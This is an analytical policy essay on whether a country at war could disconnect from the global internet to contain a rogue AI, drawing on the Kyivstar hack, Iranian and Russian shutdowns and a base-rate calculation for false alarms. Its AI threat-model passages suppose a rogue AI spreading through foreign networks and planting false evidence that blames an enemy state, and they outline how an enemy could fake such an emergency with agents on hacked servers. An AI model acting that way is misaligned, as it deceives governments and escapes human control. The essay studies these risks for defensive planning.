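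The war had damaged or destroyed about a quarter of Ukraine's telecoms infrastructure by August 2023, according to a European Union estimate cited in *Ukraine as a Laboratory of Internet Resilience* (Rohotska, 2026). Small providers lent each other equipment, and their technicians repaired cables in places where drones attack people in the open. Attacks on the power supply also took networks offline. *Internet in Ukraine* (Nabok and Kühne, 2023) lists the remedies as generators, Starlink terminals and batteries that last from 12 hours to several days.

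A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament repealed a rule that had required government data to stay in the country. Ministries could then move their records to foreign clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles, which is the opposite of what Iran and Russia have done. Storing records abroad would make isolation much more disruptive, because a government that cut Ukraine off from the global internet to keep out an AI would lose access to those records.

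A country at war would also struggle to cut all its foreign links. If each of the 600 foreign links in Aben's data had an independent 99% chance of closing properly, the chance that all of them closed would be about 0.2%. Part of the network might also be under enemy control. Russia occupied Kherson in March 2022, and by June the city's traffic was taking Russian routes. It returned to Ukrainian routes soon after Ukraine retook the city in November. The set of links a country has to cut may therefore change as the front line moves.

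### The Kyivstar outage

The closest wartime precedent for cutting a network to contain an intruder is the shutdown of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million users. Hackers began destroying its systems at about 5 a.m. on December 12, 2023. *Ukraine telecom cyberattack one of 'highest-impact' hacks of the war* (Antoniuk, 2023) reports that the company and the security services responded by switching off the entire network. *Major cyberattack on Ukrainian mobile operator disrupts banking services* (Lyngaas) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that it shut down connections to contain the attack.

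By then the hackers had been inside since at least May. Illia Vitiuk, head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that they wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. In the interview, republished by Insurance Journal (2024), he attributed the attack to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. The switch-off may have saved some systems, but it came about seven months after the break-in. A country that disconnected from the global internet after an AI had spent that long inside its networks would be in a similar position.

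Before most services returned on December 14, cash machines that used Kyivstar SIM cards stopped working, as did some card terminals. Air-raid sirens malfunctioned in several regions. AAP's *Largest cyberattack of war hits Ukraine phone operator* reports problems with the alert systems of more than 75 settlements around Kyiv. It is impossible to say how much of this disruption the hackers caused directly and how much came from switching off the network.

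Other operators reduced the harm, and people queued to buy their SIM cards. But about 1.1 million Ukrainians live in places that only Kyivstar covers. Vitiuk also thought that the other operators might not have withstood a longer overload, according to the SSU, the security service. In a nationwide blackout, there would be no other operator to switch to. Cutting connections at the border while keeping domestic service running would be much less dangerous in this respect, provided that the sirens and payment systems had no hidden foreign dependencies.

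### What armed forces and civil defence would lose

Vitiuk said the outage had no big effect on drone and missile detection or on Ukraine's military, which did not rely on telecoms operators. Armies everywhere have some links separate from the ordinary internet, but they also buy fuel, food and transport from companies that use it. The table shows what a border cut would do if domestic networks kept working.

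| Function | Separate link? | Effect of a border cut | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, drone and missile detection | Yes, in Ukraine | Probably small | Recorded for the Kyivstar outage, inferred for a border cut |
| Logistics | Only partly | Domestic deliveries continue, foreign orders and shipments stall | Inference |
| Cloud services abroad | Not usually | Ministries and suppliers lose data and programs | Ukraine's move abroad is recorded, the loss is inferred |
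| Allied intelligence | Usually, over encrypted networks | Continues if engineers exempt the right cables | Inference |
| Air-raid alerts | Sirens and radio can be separate, phone alerts are not | Some apps and notifications fail | Recorded for outages in Ukraine and Russia |
| Public information | Television and radio | People lose foreign news, maps and warnings | Recorded in Iran |

Armed forces often send encrypted traffic through fibres leased from commercial companies, so a separate military network may not have its own cables. Gateway staff could discard ordinary internet packets without affecting the military circuits, but a technician unplugging fibres at a cable landing station could cut off an allied headquarters by mistake. The register of cross-border links proposed earlier would need a secret section for such circuits.

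Commercial satellites also carry military traffic. On the first day of the 2022 invasion, an attack on the satellite company Viasat, apparently aimed at disrupting the Ukrainian government and army, disabled thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. To cut a country off completely, its government would have to ask satellite companies to switch off every terminal there, and its own soldiers might lose a link they were using to fight.

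Soldiers also rely on civilian apps more than official plans suggest. Infostart's *Biztonsági okokból akadozik vagy leáll a mobilinternet Oroszországban* (2026) notes that Russian volunteers use Telegram to gather information for troops in Ukraine, and that restricting it could anger soldiers who must then use slower tools. Telegram is a foreign service, so cutting internet connections at the border would block it completely.

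### An enemy could fake an AI emergency

In wartime, an enemy has a motive to trick a country into disconnecting itself. The Kyivstar hackers needed months of access to take one operator down for two days. If they had convinced the Ukrainian government that a rogue AI was spreading from abroad, the government might have cut the whole country's foreign connections itself. Russia could then have timed an air strike or a ground attack for the hours when Ukraine's allies were hardest to reach.

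Nobody is known to have tried this kind of deception, and the nearest documented case is much cruder. According to Filterwatch (2025), on the first day of the 2025 war people in Iran received phone calls from neighbouring countries with a recorded message that declared a state of emergency and told them to stock up on water, flour and cash. Nobody identified the callers, who targeted ordinary people rather than officials.

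An AI emergency would be easier to fake than most emergencies, because an enemy could use real AI agents. It could run an open-weight model on hacked servers in several countries, have the agents break into systems and leave notes for each other, and let investigators find the logs. Nearly all the evidence would be genuine, but it would point to the false conclusion that nobody was controlling the agents.

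If *a* is the chance of a real outbreak in a given month and *b* the chance of a convincing fake, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

As an invented example, suppose the chance of a real rogue AI alarm is one in 1,000, while the chance of a false one is one in 10,000 in peacetime and one in 100 in war. About 91% of alarms would be real in peacetime, but only 9% in war. If an internet cut prevented 60% of the harm from a rogue AI, that harm would have to be more than 1.8 times the harm caused by the cut to justify it in peacetime, and more than 18 times in war. War would probably raise this threshold for any country whose enemy could fake an alarm.

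Officials should therefore look for evidence that an enemy would find hard to forge, such as a developer's confirmation that its model's weights are missing or a machine that investigators have physically seized. Keeping alerts, military links and contact with allies working during a cut would also help, because an enemy would then gain much less by faking an emergency.

A rogue AI might also plant false signs that pointed to the enemy, and a government already at war would be quick to believe them. In RAND's exercise, players who blamed China wanted to pre-empt it. Officials who blamed a country they were already fighting might never consider that an AI was responsible.

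### A cut could look like preparation for an attack

A state that planned to attack another might first close its network border to protect itself from retaliation. OSW thinks Russia may be restricting its internet for this reason, to reduce its digital links with the outside world before it escalates against the European Union and NATO. As evidence, it cites the chaotic way officials cut mobile internet in central Moscow without warning businesses. An ordinary lack of planning would explain the same events at least as well.

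This concern predates the current shutdowns. The Atlantic Council's *Reassessing RuNet* (2021) warned that isolation could make the Kremlin feel safer from foreign hackers and so act more aggressively online. Ristolainen's *Should 'RuNet 2020' Be Taken Seriously?* argues that a closed network would strengthen Russia's offensive abilities as well as its defences. *Wargaming the cyber resilience of structurally and technologically different networks* describes an asymmetric advantage that could encourage dangerous moves abroad.

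The recorded wartime cuts do not follow this pattern. Iran closed its internet border in 2025 and 2026 after others had begun bombing it, so its enemies had no reason to see the cut as preparation for an attack. The danger would be greater if a country disconnected suddenly during a tense period, for a reason its rivals could not see. Their analysts would lose many of their usual sources at once and might well assume an attack was coming. This is an inference, but it deserves attention because nuclear-armed states could be involved.

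A few minutes before the cut, a government could reduce the risk by calling its rivals on military hotlines that don't depend on the internet. The notice it owes other members of the International Telecommunication Union would supplement the call but would be slower. The call should say what the government has found, how long it expects the cut to last, and that its armed forces are not moving. Rivals would be more likely to believe the last point if they could check it with their own satellites. An enemy in an active war would probably not believe any of it, but neutral neighbours and nuclear powers might.

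### Fighting the same AI separately

Countries facing the same AI would want to exchange the addresses of its servers, copies of its programs, and fixes for the flaws it exploits. Isolation could slow this exchange, as disconnecting MILNET in 1988 slowed the spread of fixes against the Morris worm.

Ukraine's experience shows how much foreign help can matter. In Rohotska's view, early support from private cloud companies and efforts to build up Ukraine's cyber defences were pivotal in preventing complete shutdowns. Vitiuk also disclosed that his service had caught Sandworm inside another Ukrainian operator about a year before the Kyivstar attack, because Ukrainian agents were inside Russian systems. A country that cut off all foreign traffic might lose that kind of warning too, unless its agents worked from abroad.

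Small programs and lists of addresses need very little bandwidth. A dedicated line between two national cybersecurity centres could carry them, with people checking each file before passing it on. Liaison officers in allied capitals could read the most urgent details over the phone. Larger items, such as a captured copy of the AI's weights, could travel by courier on an encrypted drive. Governments would have to set all this up before cutting the connection, since it is hard to agree on procedures with an ally afterwards.

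Countries at war with each other would find it far harder to share information about a rogue AI. A list of the flaws that an AI was using to attack one side's power stations would also show the other side's hackers how to attack them. The two sides might still exchange the addresses of the AI's servers in third countries, perhaps through a neutral state, because that would reveal less. There is no recorded example of enemies doing this against an AI.

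### Does war make a cut cheaper?

The argument that war makes isolation easier and less disruptive has some force. War already stops much foreign trade, so a cut would interrupt less of it. Banks, hospitals and phone companies may already have generators and emergency procedures. Governments tighten control of networks, which makes a cut faster to carry out. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia has blocked more than 236,000 online sources since February 2022 for allegedly spreading falsehoods about the war. Russians therefore had fewer foreign services left to lose. Emergency powers are often already in force, and an American president at war would not need to stretch the legal phrase "threat of war" to justify closing the cables.

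People may also get used to shutdowns. Russian Election Monitor notes that President Putin's approval barely changed as shutdowns spread, from 86% in May 2025 to 85% that December. In March 2026, 77% of Russians told the pollster Levada that they had had problems with mobile internet in the past month. The share who thought the country was going in the right direction fell from 73% to 55% between May 2025 and April 2026, though prices, taxes and the war could explain much of that. Most of these people still had a fixed line at home, so the polls are weak evidence of how they would react to complete isolation.

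War damage is no substitute for a deliberate cut, however. More than a year into the invasion, Ukraine still had 91% of the foreign links in Aben's data. Losing 9% of links does almost nothing to keep an AI out, and the engineers needed to close the rest would be busy repairing bombed cables. People also learn to get around restrictions under wartime censorship. At the height of Iran's cut in June 2025, 1.5 million people were using Psiphon, one of several circumvention tools, and an AI might have used any of the working connections.

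A country's remaining internet connections may also matter more in wartime than in peacetime, because evacuation warnings can't be delayed the way foreign purchases can. The wartime reduction in harm from isolation is therefore likely to be largest for a country like Russia, which fights with few allies and has already moved many services onto domestic networks. Ukraine keeps government data in foreign clouds and receives weapons from abroad, so the same cut would probably do far more harm there than in peacetime.
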